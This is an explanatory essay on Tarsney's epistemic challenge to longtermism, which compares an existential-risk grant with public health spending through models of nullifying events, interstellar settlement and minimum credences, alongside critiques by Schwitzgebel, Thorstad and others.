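# Christian Tarsney's epistemic challenge to longtermism and the value of reducing AI risk

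## Longtermism and the case that the far future is too unpredictable to count

Longtermism is the view that the possible effects of our actions on the far future mainly determine what we ought to do. According to Steele (2022), in *'Longtermism'*, the philosopher William MacAskill coined the word in 2017 for a milder claim, that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, credit the reasoning to earlier work by Nick Bostrom and Nick Beckstead. Bostrom argued in 2003 that total utilitarians should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space, and Beckstead argued in 2013 that humanity's long-term trajectory matters most.

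The argument for longtermism starts from how large the future could be. Even if humanity never leaves Earth, it could survive for about 500 million years before a brightening Sun makes the planet too hot for complex life. If our descendants settle other star systems, they could use far more resources than Earth holds. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives has the same expected value as saving a thousand lives for certain. If the future holds trillions of people, then by this rule a very small improvement in humanity's prospects outweighs almost anything a donor could do for people alive today.

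All of this assumes that we can tell which actions make the far future better. The philosopher Christian Tarsney asks whether, as we look further ahead, the stakes grow faster than our ability to predictably influence them shrinks. His test case is a philanthropist who can spend $1 million on public health in developing countries or on reducing existential risks, meaning risks of events that would destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Tarsney presented the work in a June 2019 talk at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a centre of longtermist research. He revised it in 2020 and again as the institute's Working Paper No. 3-2022, and the journal *Synthese* published it in 2023.

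In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney grants longtermists a favourable moral framework so that he can examine unpredictability alone. He assumes that rational agents assign precise probabilities to whatever matters for a decision, that total welfare measures how good an outcome is, and that agents should maximise expected value. These assumptions set aside other reasons to reject longtermism, such as the view that we owe nothing to people who may never exist, or a refusal to act on tiny probabilities. On empirical questions, however, he picks values unfavourable to longtermism.

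### The forecasting record

Tarsney gives four reasons for pessimism about predicting the far future. First, experts often forecast politics and economics badly, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported in 2005 that in some areas they do little better than chance. Second, the few studies that compare short forecasts with longer ones show that accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens. Third, complex systems can be so sensitive to their starting conditions that a tiny difference now produces a huge one later. If human societies behave like that, nobody could measure the present precisely enough to steer the distant future. Fourth, hardly anyone in history is known to have foreseen events centuries ahead, let alone the results of their own actions. Tarsney allows a possible exception for founders of dynasties and family fortunes, who may have predicted something about their distant heirs.

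The worry that the far future is too unpredictable to count goes back at least to 1903, when G. E. Moore wrote in *Principia Ethica* that no one who acts rationally would rely on "any forecast that went beyond a few centuries at most".

There is less data on long-range forecasting than the confidence of some sceptics suggests. Tarsney knows of no dataset of forecasts that look more than a century ahead. Researchers usually call a forecast long-term if it looks ten years or more ahead, and many old forecasts are too vague to score. Tetlock has written that the accuracy of his experts "declined toward chance five years out", but Tarsney points out that in the same data it stayed significantly above chance. The case for pessimism about predicting millennia ahead is therefore extrapolated from decades. The extrapolation is reasonable, but it casts more doubt on some predictions than on others.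 A forecaster who has no idea which states will exist in the year 3000 can still say with some confidence that none will exist if humanity dies out before then.

### Schwitzgebel's washout argument

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, takes the scepticism much further. He thinks nothing we can do now gives us good reason to expect a non-negligible positive influence on the future more than a billion years away, so we should leave that future out of our decisions altogether. He sketched the argument in a 2022 blog post, *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, and defended it at the Global Priorities Institute in June 2024, a visit he describes in *The Meta-Epistemic Objection to Longtermism* (2024). The full paper, which has the same title as the 2022 post (Schwitzgebel 2025), is forthcoming in the journal *Utilitas*. He has three versions of the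 argument.

The infinite version supposes that the universe lasts forever and that chance fluctuations or new cosmic inflation eventually produce new galaxies. Almost every action would then have infinitely many good effects and infinitely many bad ones. If a donation does a finite amount of good, m, in the near term, its total value is m + ∞ − ∞, which is undefined, and so is the total value of burning down a neighbour's house. Even with 99.9% confidence that this cosmology is false, the donation's expected value is 0.999m + 0.001(∞ − ∞), which is still undefined.

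This is a problem for anyone who adds up consequences without a time limit, including a donor who cares about malaria, so it gives little reason to favour public health over existential risk. Schwitzgebel accepts that one could reasonably stop counting at the heat death of the universe, because we know nothing about our effects after it. He asks why ignorance should not also justify stopping much sooner.

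He supports that point with stories in his cluelessness version. In one, a nuclear war today has a 5% chance of destroying humanity, but if it does not, the survivors take existential risk more seriously for the next 10,000 years, and the risk per century drops from 2% to 1.9%. Without the war, humanity's chance of surviving those hundred centuries is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13.3%. With the war, it is 0.95 × 0.981¹⁰⁰, or 14.0%, so the war is the safer choice on these numbers.

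Schwitzgebel makes the case for nuclear war only to show how easily one can tell a story about the distant future, attach numbers to it and reach almost any conclusion. In another of his stories, humanity's peaceful extinction is best because it leaves the planet in good shape for dolphins. He thinks we have no good way to judge between such stories, and that our ignorance is deep enough that billion-year effects should not enter the calculation at all. This is a stronger claim than that the odds are close to even. If they were 50.1% to 49.9%, a longtermist could multiply the small difference by trillions of lives and still get a large expected value.

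In *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022), the philosopher Richard Chappell responded to an earlier blog version of the nuclear example. He finds it far-fetched that a rebuilt civilization would learn from a catastrophe in its distant past, since governments were failing to invest seriously in preventing the next pandemic two years into the last one. Schwitzgebel's own numbers strengthen this objection, because with the others unchanged, the survivors' extra caution has to last about 5,000 years to make up for the initial 5% risk. The example therefore depends on the kind of lasting influence that Schwitzgebel elsewhere calls implausible.

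Chappell also defends a general presumption that whatever increases humanity's wealth, knowledge and capacity to solve problems tends to improve the long run, unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Schwitzgebel offered such a reason in the comments under the post, arguing that technology has probably made the 21st century more dangerous for humanity's survival than the 17th was. Chappell conceded that particular technologies bring new risks but denied that this leaves us clueless about health and development in general. Much of the dispute is about where the burden of proof lies, which the two never settled. Chappell's presumption seems more reliable for public health than for research into powerful technologies.

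According to the negligibility version, we can guess which actions help, but their expected effect on the far future is too small to matter. Take a donation meant to bring about a trillion extra happy lives a billion years from now. It makes that difference only if an unbroken chain of events connects it to those lives. Each event must be one that would not have happened without the donation and that the final outcome requires. The chain breaks if humanity later dies out anyway, or if humanity would have survived without the donation. If the chance of a break is 50% per century, the chance that the chain lasts a billion years, or ten million centuries, is less than one in 10 to the power of a million.

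Longtermists reply that our own time may be unusually dangerous and that survivors of the next few thousand years could be much safer. To account for this, Schwitzgebel allows a 1% chance that humanity, if it survives the next 10,000 years, nearly eliminates existential risk and locks in good values. After that, he assumes the chance of extinction or some other washout is only 1% per million years. The probability of avoiding a washout for the full billion years is then 0.01 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 2.3 million.

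That greatly reduces the donation's already small chance of success, but by far less than in the 50% case, and it would still leave a great deal of expected value if the future could hold, say, 10³⁰ lives. To get a negligible result, Schwitzgebel has to assume something harsher, such as a thousand independent one-in-ten chances that must all succeed. The conclusion depends on the rate at which the chain breaks, and he says he is not committed to particular odds.

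Schwitzgebel is also concerned with a more distant future than Tarsney's comparison requires. Tarsney counts everything more than 1,000 years from now as the far future, and he notes that if events a billion years away make any real difference to the expected value of the existential-risk grant, its effects in nearer centuries are already enough to make it better than public health spending. Someone could therefore accept all of Schwitzgebel's conclusions about the billion-year future without settling Tarsney's comparison. Schwitzgebel is willing to consider effects about a thousand years ahead, and he thinks AI risk is worth taking seriously for its effects on our grandchildren and, "much more conjecturally", in six hundred years.

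### Thorstad's limits and the asteroid reply

David Thorstad, a philosopher formerly at the Global Priorities Institute, makes a more moderate case in *The scope of longtermism*. He gives three reasons for thinking that few decisions have a best option whose expected long-term benefits exceed the expected short-term effects of every alternative.

He calls one of them rapid diminution. Larger long-term effects are usually less likely, and their expected value depends on how fast the probabilities fall. Some of Schwitzgebel's toy numbers show how much this rate matters. If an action has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing a trillion extra lives, and each tenfold larger benefit is ten times less likely, then every step adds one expected life. With a largest possible population of 10⁵⁰, the total is 39 expected lives. If the chance instead starts at one in ten quadrillion and each step is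 twenty times less likely, the total never exceeds a five-thousandth of an expected life, however large the future population could be.

Thorstad's evidence that the probabilities do fall fast comes from persistence studies, a branch of economics that looks for lasting effects of historical events. Half a century after American bombing in Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least affected areas. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Some studies do find lasting effects, for instance that the African slave trade may have lowered social trust in the regions it hit hardest, but Thorstad notes that such findings are rare and often disputed. These studies measure how far regions recover, so they are less informative about extinction, which allows no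 recovery. Thorstad agrees that extinction is a harder case for his argument.

An action's long-run effects wash out, in Thorstad's usage, when the possible good and bad ones cancel in expectation. The Roman sack of Carthage changed the course of Western history, but it is still difficult to say whether for better or worse. Thorstad suggests that when we know almost nothing about an action's long-run value, we should start from a probability distribution centred on zero and let weak evidence move us only a little. He borrows a formula from the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, which multiplies the forecast by D = 1/(1 + N/P), where N is the variance of the forecast's error and P is the variance of the starting distribution. If N is 99 times P, then D is 0.01, and a forecast of 1,000 lives saved should raise the estimate from zero to just ten.

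His remaining limit is that people are unaware of some of their options. Perhaps treating seventeen particular children for blindness on particular days would transform the world's future. But a donor who cannot identify those children does nothing wrong by not choosing that option, and its existence does not make longtermism true of her decision.

Thorstad accepts one likely exception, the Space Guard Survey. Since the 1990s this project, funded by the US Congress, has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, at a cost of $70 million. Astronomers have a good record of long-range prediction, and the benefit, continued survival, could last a very long time.

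He puts the cost at about $7 per expected future life on the lowest estimate of the future's size, 10¹³ lives. That figure looks like an error. In his accepted manuscript, he assumes one large impact per 6,000 centuries and a one-in-a-million chance that an undetected impact causes extinction. Those inputs imply about 1,700 expected lives, or some $42,000 each, well above the several thousand dollars that the best health charities need to save a life. On larger estimates, which run up to 10⁵⁵ lives, the survey easily beats those charities. But even in the most predictable case, the result depends on the estimate of the future's size.

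The exception was disputed in May 2025, when Mathers (2025) put that question to the Effective Altruism Forum in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*. The economist Philip Trammell replied that Greaves and MacAskill had refuted *The scope of longtermism* before Thorstad wrote it. They argue that a gift to the Planetary Society or the B612 Foundation, which support asteroid monitoring, does more than twice as much good in the long term as a gift to the best charity on GiveWell's list does in the short term. (GiveWell evaluates charities by cost-effectiveness.) A donor can always choose the asteroid gift, so every decision about where to give a dollar falls within the scope of longtermism, even if the long-term effects of nearly all other actions wash out.

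Other users objected that asteroids are a poor stand-in for what longtermists mostly fund. Karthik Tadepalli called the reply a motte and bailey, meaning that it defended an easy claim in place of the contested one. David T said that asteroids do not become "sneaky" when we monitor them, and that longtermists themselves disagree over which AI spending helps and which does harm. He added that if near-term AI risk is high, protection against asteroids is worth less, since there may be no long future to protect. Trammell answered that he was defending only the claim that Thorstad had missed his target, not AI risk reduction or longtermism. He agreed that David T's doubts about the value of donating to asteroid protection were reasonable but said Thorstad had not raised them.

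Trammell is right about the definition. One sufficiently good option is enough for longtermism to apply to a donor's decision, and Thorstad's paper does not show that asteroid monitoring today falls short. But this does not help someone decide whether to fund work on AI, where the evidence is weaker and forecasts are harder. Such work can also backfire. Thorstad's example is the $30 million or more that effective altruists put into OpenAI in the hope of making the industry safer, which may have helped fund a developer of dangerous systems. AI spending therefore needs its own estimate, which cannot be assumed to be as precise as the one for asteroids.

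### How Tarsney narrows the question

Tarsney distinguishes two challenges that are often conflated in these debates. The control challenge is that we lack the power to improve the far future substantially, however much we know. The epistemic challenge is that actions that would improve it may exist, but we cannot distinguish them from useless and harmful ones. He finds the epistemic challenge much more plausible, and explains why with a thought experiment about a person with ordinary human abilities who knows the objective probability of every consequence of everything she might do. She could write instructions for the most important people and institutions, and include enough new theorems and accurate predictions to convince them. It seems very likely that she would find some way to improve the far future. Tarsney concludes that if we cannot do the same, it is because we lack her knowledge.

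He then restricts himself to what he calls persistent-difference strategies. These are attempts to put the world into a better state that then lasts, when it would otherwise have stayed in a worse one. Preventing extinction is an example, and so is securing a constitutional right that might otherwise never have existed. Speeding up economic growth is not, and he leaves it aside. The expected value of a persistent-difference strategy depends on four factors:

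- **Importance:** how much better the target state is than the alternative.
- **Tractability:** how far we can raise the probability of reaching it.
- **Persistence:** how long the target state lasts once we are in it.
- **Complement persistence:** how long the worse state would have lasted without us.

The last of these is easy to overlook. If humanity went extinct but another intelligent species soon built an equally good civilization, preventing our extinction would add only the value of having a civilization during the gap.

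Tarsney concentrates on persistence and complement persistence. Doubts about them compound every year, like a discount rate, so they can cut an estimate by many orders of magnitude. He thinks plausible doubts about importance or tractability are unlikely to cut it as much. Doubts about whether changes last also affect the choice between the two grants, because they reduce the value of the long-term grant far more, whereas a general doubt about altruists' ability to change the world counts against public health programmes as well as work on existential risk.

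The second reason is less secure than the first. Public health programmes are supported by trials and mortality statistics, so a sceptic can doubt the tractability of reducing existential risk without doubting bed nets to the same degree. Tarsney also assumes that a donor considers the existential-risk grant only if she judges that it makes survival more likely. Schwitzgebel, in his cluelessness argument, and Thorstad, in much of his argument about washing out, deny that she can justify that judgement. Tarsney's calculations do not address this objection, but they do test the negligibility argument. He treats the yearly rate of events that wipe out the grant's effect as an unknown and works out how high it must be for public health to be the better choice.

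## Tarsney's two models and what they yield

Tarsney's philanthropist could spend her $1 million on reducing existential risk, such as by funding research on pandemics from novel pathogens, or on public health. To value the public health grant, Tarsney uses a 2021 GiveWell estimate that vitamin A supplements save a life for about $3,000. At that rate, $1 million saves about 333 lives. He counts each as 30 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, or years of life in full health), for a total of 10,000 QALYs, and calls this amount of value one valon.

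On this scale, burning the money is worth zero and spending it on public health is worth one valon, so the existential-risk grant must be worth more than one valon to be the better choice. A grant worth half a valon would do as much good as saving about 170 lives and would still be the worse choice. Tarsney also gives the grant no credit for benefits in the next 1,000 years, including those to people alive today. This omission makes little difference because he assumes the grant affects the risk so slightly that a thousand years of civilization at its present scale would add only about 0.00001 valons.

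### Nullifying events

The far future begins at t = 0, 1,000 years from now. The grant adds a small amount, p, to the probability that an intelligent civilization exists at that time somewhere in the region of the universe we could reach. If the grant makes the difference, a civilization exists that otherwise would not, and it produces value every year.

This continues until what Tarsney calls an exogenous nullifying event, after which it no longer matters whether the grant succeeded. A negative nullifying event destroys civilization. If a war wipes out humanity in the year 40,000, an earlier rescue stops producing benefits then. A positive one creates a civilization where there was none, such as when another intelligent species evolves on Earth after our extinction. From then on, there would be a civilization even without the grant.

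The rate r is the expected number of nullifying events per year, counting both kinds. If r is constant, the probability that none has happened by year t is e^(−rt). With r at one in 10,000, that probability is 37% after 10,000 years and about one in 22,000 after 100,000 years. Economists use the same formula to discount future benefits at a fixed rate. Here the discount reflects the shrinking chance that the grant still affects whether later people exist, not a view that they matter less.

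Tarsney keeps r constant partly for simplicity. He is also reluctant to rely on the danger falling once humanity has spread to other stars, as many longtermists expect. Settling space protects against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but much less against engineered pathogens or artificial superintelligence. And most of the risks that worry us today were unimaginable a century ago, so new technologies may bring more.

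In his 2019 talk he gave the more basic reason that we have no information suggesting such events are more likely in one period of the far future than in another. Thornley, in his *Summary* of the paper for the Global Priorities Institute, notes that a constant r is compatible with a "time of perils", in which existential risk is high now but soon declines, because r applies only after the first 1,000 years. A constant rate makes the existential-risk grant less valuable than a falling rate would, though a rising rate would reduce its value further.

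### The cubic growth model

In Tarsney's main model, humanity eventually settles other star systems, spreading in all directions at a steady speed. The settled region is a sphere, so its volume grows with the cube of time. The expected value of the existential-risk grant, L, is:

EV(L) = p × ∫₀^(t_f) (v_e + v_s·n((t − t_l)s)) · e^(−rt) dt

The expression in the large brackets is the value of having a civilization in year t. It is the yearly value produced on Earth, v_e, plus the yearly value produced around all settled stars, which is v_s per star times the number of settled stars. Settlement starts at time t_l and advances at speed s, so by year t it has covered a distance of (t − t_l)s, and n gives the number of stars within that distance. The factor e^(−rt) is the chance that no nullifying event has happened by year t. The integral adds up the value over all years until t_f, when the universe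 can no longer support life, and p is the grant's effect on the probability of reaching t = 0 with a civilization.

To estimate p, Tarsney asks how much humanity could improve its chance of surviving the next 1,000 years if it devoted all its time and resources to that goal. He considers one percentage point a very safe minimum. Five billion people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year work 10¹³ hours a year, or 10¹⁶ hours in 1,000 years. A million dollars pays about ten people for a year, or 20,000 hours, which is two trillionths of the total. If every hour contributes equally, the million dollars buys two trillionths of one percentage point, so p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

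Tarsney thinks one could justify a figure several orders of magnitude higher. Few people work on existential risk today, so the best opportunities should still be open, and money spent now can help against dangers at any time in the next 1,000 years. However, p is net of any chance that the grant backfires.

The remaining values are easier to state:

- **Earth:** v_e is 6 × 10⁵ valons a year, or 6 billion QALYs, roughly what Tarsney thinks humanity produces now.
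- **Other stars:** v_s is 3 × 10⁴ valons per star per year, which corresponds to 300 million people living happy lives around an average star. He chose a number well below Earth's population because most stars are red dwarfs and many lack Earth-like planets. Much larger values are possible if civilizations use the energy of whole stars to run simulated minds.
- **Speed:** s is a tenth of the speed of light. Tarsney admits that this is less cautious than his other choices.
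- **Start and end:** settlement begins at t = 0, and t_f is 10¹⁴ years, when the last stars burn out. Neither date has much effect on the comparison.

### The threshold for r

Tarsney spreads the Milky Way's 200 billion stars evenly through a sphere with a radius of 130,000 light-years, which gives 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ stars per cubic light-year. After t years, settlers have travelled 0.1t light-years and, as long as they are still within the galaxy, have reached about 9.2 × 10⁻⁸ × t³ stars, or about 92,000 after 10,000 years. At 3 × 10⁴ valons per star per year, these stars yield about 0.0028 × t³ valons a year.

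The integral of e^(−rt) over all future time is 1/r, and the integral of t³e^(−rt) is 6/r⁴. Multiplying by the yearly values and by p gives:

EV(L) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁸/r + 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶/r⁴

The part divided by r comes from Earth, and the part divided by r⁴ comes from the stars. The total equals one valon when r is about 0.000135, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years on average. The existential-risk grant is better than public health only when such events are rarer than that.

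| r (events per year) | Average time between events | Value of the existential-risk grant (public health = 1) | Time after t = 0 by which 99% of the value has arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 years | 0.00034 | 10,000 years |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 years | 3.3 | 100,000 years |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 years | 33,000 | 1 million years |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million years | 47 million | 5.6 million years |

Dividing r by ten makes the grant about 10,000 times as valuable. Civilization then has ten times as long, on average, before the first nullifying event, and in that time it can reach a thousand times as many stars. The increase is smaller in the last row of the table because settlers reach the edge of the Milky Way after 1.3 million years, and stars beyond it are about 76,000 times sparser. The short formula no longer holds at those distances, so Tarsney's full calculation gives a lower value than the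 formula would.

The fourth power also makes the threshold insensitive to errors in the other numbers. In the October 2019 version of the paper, Tarsney compared the existential-risk grant with cash transfers to people in extreme poverty, which he valued at 3,000 QALYs per million dollars. When he replaced the cash transfers with a public health programme that did more than three times as much good per dollar, the threshold fell only from 0.000182 to 0.000135. For the same reason, p would have to be about 10,000 times larger to raise the threshold tenfold.

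The speed of settlement matters more, because it determines the radius of the sphere. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that settlers would have little reason to move on until their new planet became crowded. If that takes 1,000 years and the next star is five light-years away, humanity expands at 0.5% of the speed of light. Using that speed in Tarsney's model, Thorstad finds that the threshold falls almost tenfold, to 0.0000145. His speed is also a guess, but it is based on what settlers would want to do, while Tarsney's is based mostly on what spacecraft could achieve.

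Tarsney considers the threshold of 0.000135, or 0.0135% a year, to be at the high end of plausible long-term values of r, so most plausible values would favour the existential-risk grant. But today's risk may be higher. The most pessimistic academic estimate he knows of is from the astronomer Martin Rees, who in 2003 gave humanity a 50% chance of surviving the century, or a risk of about 0.7% a year. Other estimates generally imply at least 0.01% a year, just below the threshold. If today's risk continued indefinitely, public health would win on all but the most optimistic of these estimates. The existential-risk grant wins if a civilization that has survived another 1,000 years is considerably safer than ours. That is plausible, since its survival would be some evidence of safety, but we cannot infer from this how low the risk would be.

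The table also shows that the result depends little on the billion-year future that concerns Schwitzgebel. At r = 10⁻⁵, everything the grant achieves more than 1.8 million years after t = 0 adds up to one valon, out of a total of 33,000. To reverse the result, a sceptic has to show that the grant does not improve our chances of survival, that humanity will not settle the stars, or that the grant's effects are likely to disappear within thousands of years. Tarsney suggests that we should perhaps be longtermists only on the scale of thousands or millions of years.

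### If humanity never settles other stars

Interstellar travel may prove impossible, or our descendants may not want it. For this case, Tarsney removes the stars from the equation and keeps only the constant yearly value of civilization on Earth:

EV(L) = p × v_e × ∫₀^(t_f) e^(−rt) dt

He calls this the steady state model. He also lowers t_f to 500 million years, when Earth may become uninhabitable. Even if no nullifying event happened, the existential-risk grant would be worth only six valons. The grant beats public health only if r is below 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, or fewer than one event every 83 million years. Tarsney thinks the yearly chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth may exceed this threshold, even without counting wars or pandemics.

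In this model the threshold rises in direct proportion to p and v_e. Tarsney tries p = 10⁻¹⁰, meaning that spending $1 million reduces the near-term risk by one in ten billion, and a future civilization in the Solar System that produces 100 times as much value as Earth does today. The threshold then becomes 0.006 a year, or about a 45% chance of a nullifying event per century, which is close to Rees's estimate of the present danger. Raising p alone would give a threshold of 0.00006 a year, still below the lowest of the usual estimates for today. So if the future is Earth-bound, much of the argument depends on how much $1 million can reduce the risk and how many people will live here.

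Even the assumption that Earth continues to produce as much value as it does today may be less cautious than it looks. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. By t = 0, Earth's population would be a small fraction of its present size, and v_e would shrink with it. But this projection extends the trends of recent decades over many centuries, so anyone who doubts that we can foresee the distant future has reason to doubt the projection too.

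### The first thousand years

In a 2022 critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry object that Tarsney starts to account for fading influence only after 1,000 years. In their imagined conversation between a longtermist and a sceptic, the sceptic doubts that anyone can predict important matters even ten years ahead, and is astonished to learn that the grant's effect must first last 1,000 years. The critics would prefer a version with no waiting time. They think that adjusting p instead would add complexity that is hard to justify.

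The objection does not refute Tarsney's estimate, because he defines p as the change in the probability that humanity survives the whole 1,000 years, which already accounts for the chance that some other catastrophe intervenes. He starts by assuming that humanity could raise this probability by one percentage point if it devoted all its efforts to survival, and that seems reasonable even in a very dangerous world. If the risk is 50% per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is about 0.1%. Raising it to 1.1% would require cutting the risk to about 36% per century.

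Friedman and colleagues point out that some effects fade by themselves. A programme that teaches political leaders to defuse nuclear crises may do nothing once those leaders retire. This also lowers p, because the programme helps humanity survive only if a crisis comes while its lessons still matter. If it prevents a catastrophe, the benefit continues after the leaders leave office.

The objection does apply to estimates of how much a grant reduces risk in the near term. To get p, such a reduction has to be multiplied by the chance that humanity survives the remaining centuries until t = 0. Tarsney openly ignores this difference when he compares his p with published estimates for the next 100 years. Thorstad makes a related criticism of longtermist calculations in general. People today may be able to reduce the risk in their own century, but they have much less control over the total risk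 across many centuries, which determines whether humanity reaches the far future.

The size of the correction depends on how dangerous the intervening centuries are. Suppose a grant prevents a catastrophe in the next few years, so that almost all of the 1,000 years remain. The *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, according to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad. At that rate, the chance of surviving the 1,000 years is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. At 50% per century, it is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The correction adds only one multiplication to the model, but it requires an estimate of near-term risk, on which experts disagree widely.

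If a grant reduces the near-term risk by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, the threshold in the cubic growth model falls from 0.000135 to about 0.000105 in the 0.1% case and to about 0.000024 in the 50% case. For the existential-risk grant to be the better choice, the yearly risk would have to drop to about a tenth of its present level in the 0.1% case and to less than a two-hundredth in the 50% case. Higher present risk may also give donors more risk to remove, which would raise the value of the grant. But someone who supports the grant because the coming centuries are extremely dangerous must also explain why later centuries will be so much safer.

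## Uncertainty about the future and the reliance on tiny probabilities

The expected value of the existential-risk grant is an average over every rate of nullifying events, r, that a donor considers possible, and a few unlikely rates can contribute almost all of it. Tarsney therefore thinks it is a mistake for her to choose between the grants by comparing only her best guess of r with the thresholds.

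Suppose she is certain that humanity will settle the stars if it survives, and she gives a 99.9% probability to r = 10⁻³ and 0.1% to r = 10⁻⁶. Her average estimate of r is about 10⁻³, and at that rate the grant is worth only 0.00034 valons. But if r is 10⁻⁶, the grant is worth 47 million valons, and the 0.1% chance of this makes the expected value about 47,000 valons, more than 100 million times the value calculated from her average r.

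Uncertainty about r makes the effective discount rate fall over time, even though r never changes. The longer civilization goes without a nullifying event, the more likely it is that such events are rare. In this example, the expected rate starts at about 0.001 a year. If nothing has happened after 10,000 years, it is about 0.000045, and after 20,000 years it is almost exactly 0.000001, because the higher value of r has become very unlikely.

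### Minimum credences

The obvious remedy is to choose a full probability distribution for every unknown quantity. Tarsney avoids this because the answer would depend heavily on the extreme ends of the distributions, and nobody has the data to estimate those. Instead, he picks one value of each quantity that favours the grant and asks how little probability a person could give to values at least that favourable without being overconfident. He proposes four such floors:

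- **Settlement:** at least 1 in 1,000 that humanity, if it survives the next 1,000 years, will eventually settle other star systems.
- **Stability:** at least 1 in 1,000 that r is 10⁻⁶ or lower.
- **Speed:** at least 1 in 100 that settlement advances at 80% of the speed of light or faster.
- **Value per star:** at least 1 in a million that each star yields 10²⁰ valons a year or more.

The floors for stability, speed and value apply on the assumption that settlement happens.

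The figure of 10²⁰ valons comes from Tarsney's Dyson Spheres scenario. A Dyson sphere is a hypothetical structure that surrounds a star and captures its energy, which a future civilization could use to run computers that simulate happy minds. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that an average star could support the equivalent of 10²⁵ happy human lives at a time. A valon is 10,000 QALYs, so that would be 10²¹ valons a year. Tarsney's figure is a tenth of that, but still more than three quadrillion times the value per star in his main model.

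To calculate a minimum, Tarsney gives all remaining probability to his pessimistic values: no settlement, r = 10⁻³, and his earlier estimates for everything else. With the stability floor, for example, the probability of both settlement and an r of 10⁻⁶ or less is at least 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. In that case the grant is worth at least 4.74 × 10⁷ valons, so this possibility alone adds 10⁻⁶ × 4.74 × 10⁷ = 47.4 valons to its expected value.

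| Floors used, in addition to settlement | Joint probability | Minimum value of the existential-risk grant (public health = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻³ | 0.000012 |
| Speed | 10⁻⁵ | 0.000014 |
| Stability | 10⁻⁶ | 47 |
| Value per star | 10⁻⁹ | 1,100 |
| Stability and speed | 10⁻⁸ | 48 |
| Speed and value per star | 10⁻¹¹ | 6,800 |
| Stability and value per star | 10⁻¹² | 1.58 × 10¹¹ |
| All three | 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹¹ |

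Speed makes little difference, but either stability or value per star is enough to put the grant ahead of public health. The combined figures assume that the favourable possibilities are independent or tend to occur together. They would be lower if, for example, civilizations able to enclose whole stars also had more dangerous weapons.

An anonymous reviewer told Tarsney that the probabilities of Dyson spheres and of such high speeds might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, roughly the chance of getting heads 3,300 times in a row. Tarsney considers this overconfident. Both technologies look feasible, and because energy and materials are useful for almost any goal, a civilization that could harvest whole stars might well choose to. He admits that the floors are partly subjective and encourages readers to try their own.

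The reviewer's figure would not reverse the result anyway. Even if a donor gives no weight to Dyson spheres or fast travel, the stability floor makes the grant worth 47 valons. Its value would fall below one only if the donor thought the chance that humanity both settles the stars and gets r down to 10⁻⁶ was less than one in 47 million.

Thorstad objects to this general form of argument in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), where he calls it the "nontrivial probability gambit". Someone gives a small but not negligible probability to a claim with enormous stakes, and the stakes then determine the conclusion. Thorstad thinks that strong and initially implausible claims need extensive argument before they deserve even a small probability.

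The stability floor seems most vulnerable to this objection. Tarsney defends it by saying that we cannot be extremely confident that future civilization will be no safer than ours. But a rate of 10⁻⁶ is about a hundred times lower than even the more optimistic estimates of today's risk, so reaching it would require much more than some improvement in safety. One in 1,000 may still be a reasonable minimum, but Tarsney gives little evidence for choosing it over one in a million, which would reduce the 47 valons to 0.05.

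### Equally vast bad futures

Friedman and colleagues point out that the method counts enormous good futures but assumes away equally enormous bad ones. Settlers might take factory farming to every planet they reach, or build computers around stars that simulate miserable minds. Tarsney rules this out in a footnote, where he assumes without argument that the average value per star is not negative across all outcomes below the Dyson sphere level.

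A very small probability is enough to make it false. A Dyson-scale future full of suffering would be worth −10²⁰ valons per star per year, compared with 3 × 10⁴ for ordinary happy settlement. The bad future therefore cancels the ordinary good one if it is just 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ times as likely. (Friedman and colleagues put the threshold at 10⁻¹⁴, but their own rounded values, 10⁴ and 10²⁰, give 10⁻¹⁶.)

But good Dyson-scale futures also count. If a donor thinks the good version has a one-in-a-million chance and the bad version half that, about half of the combined result remains, or some 80 billion valons. The floors don't establish which version is more likely, and if she thinks the bad one is, the expected value of settlement becomes negative, and so does that of the grant.

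Friedman and colleagues think good futures probably outweigh bad ones, and they do not believe the omission changes the paper's outcome. But their objection matters to a donor who shares the reviewer's doubts. If she dismisses happy Dyson-scale futures, she can keep the figure of 47 valons only by dismissing miserable ones just as firmly.

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson raises a more basic difficulty in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*. He argues that our evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution for which the expected value of humanity's future is undefined. This can happen when the probabilities of extreme outcomes, both good and bad, do not fall fast enough for the probability-weighted sum of values to converge. Ordinary expected value theory would then imply that no option we face in practice is better than another, so it could not recommend public health programs either.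 Wilkinson thinks a stronger version of the theory might solve the problem.

### Fanaticism

Even if the good futures outweigh the bad, the grant's advantage can depend on very unlikely events. Under the stability floor, the grant must first make the difference to whether humanity survives, and the probability that it does so is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The surviving civilization must then settle the stars and become very stable, which has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The probability of both is 2 × 10⁻²⁰. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let such tiny probabilities of enormous value decide a choice.

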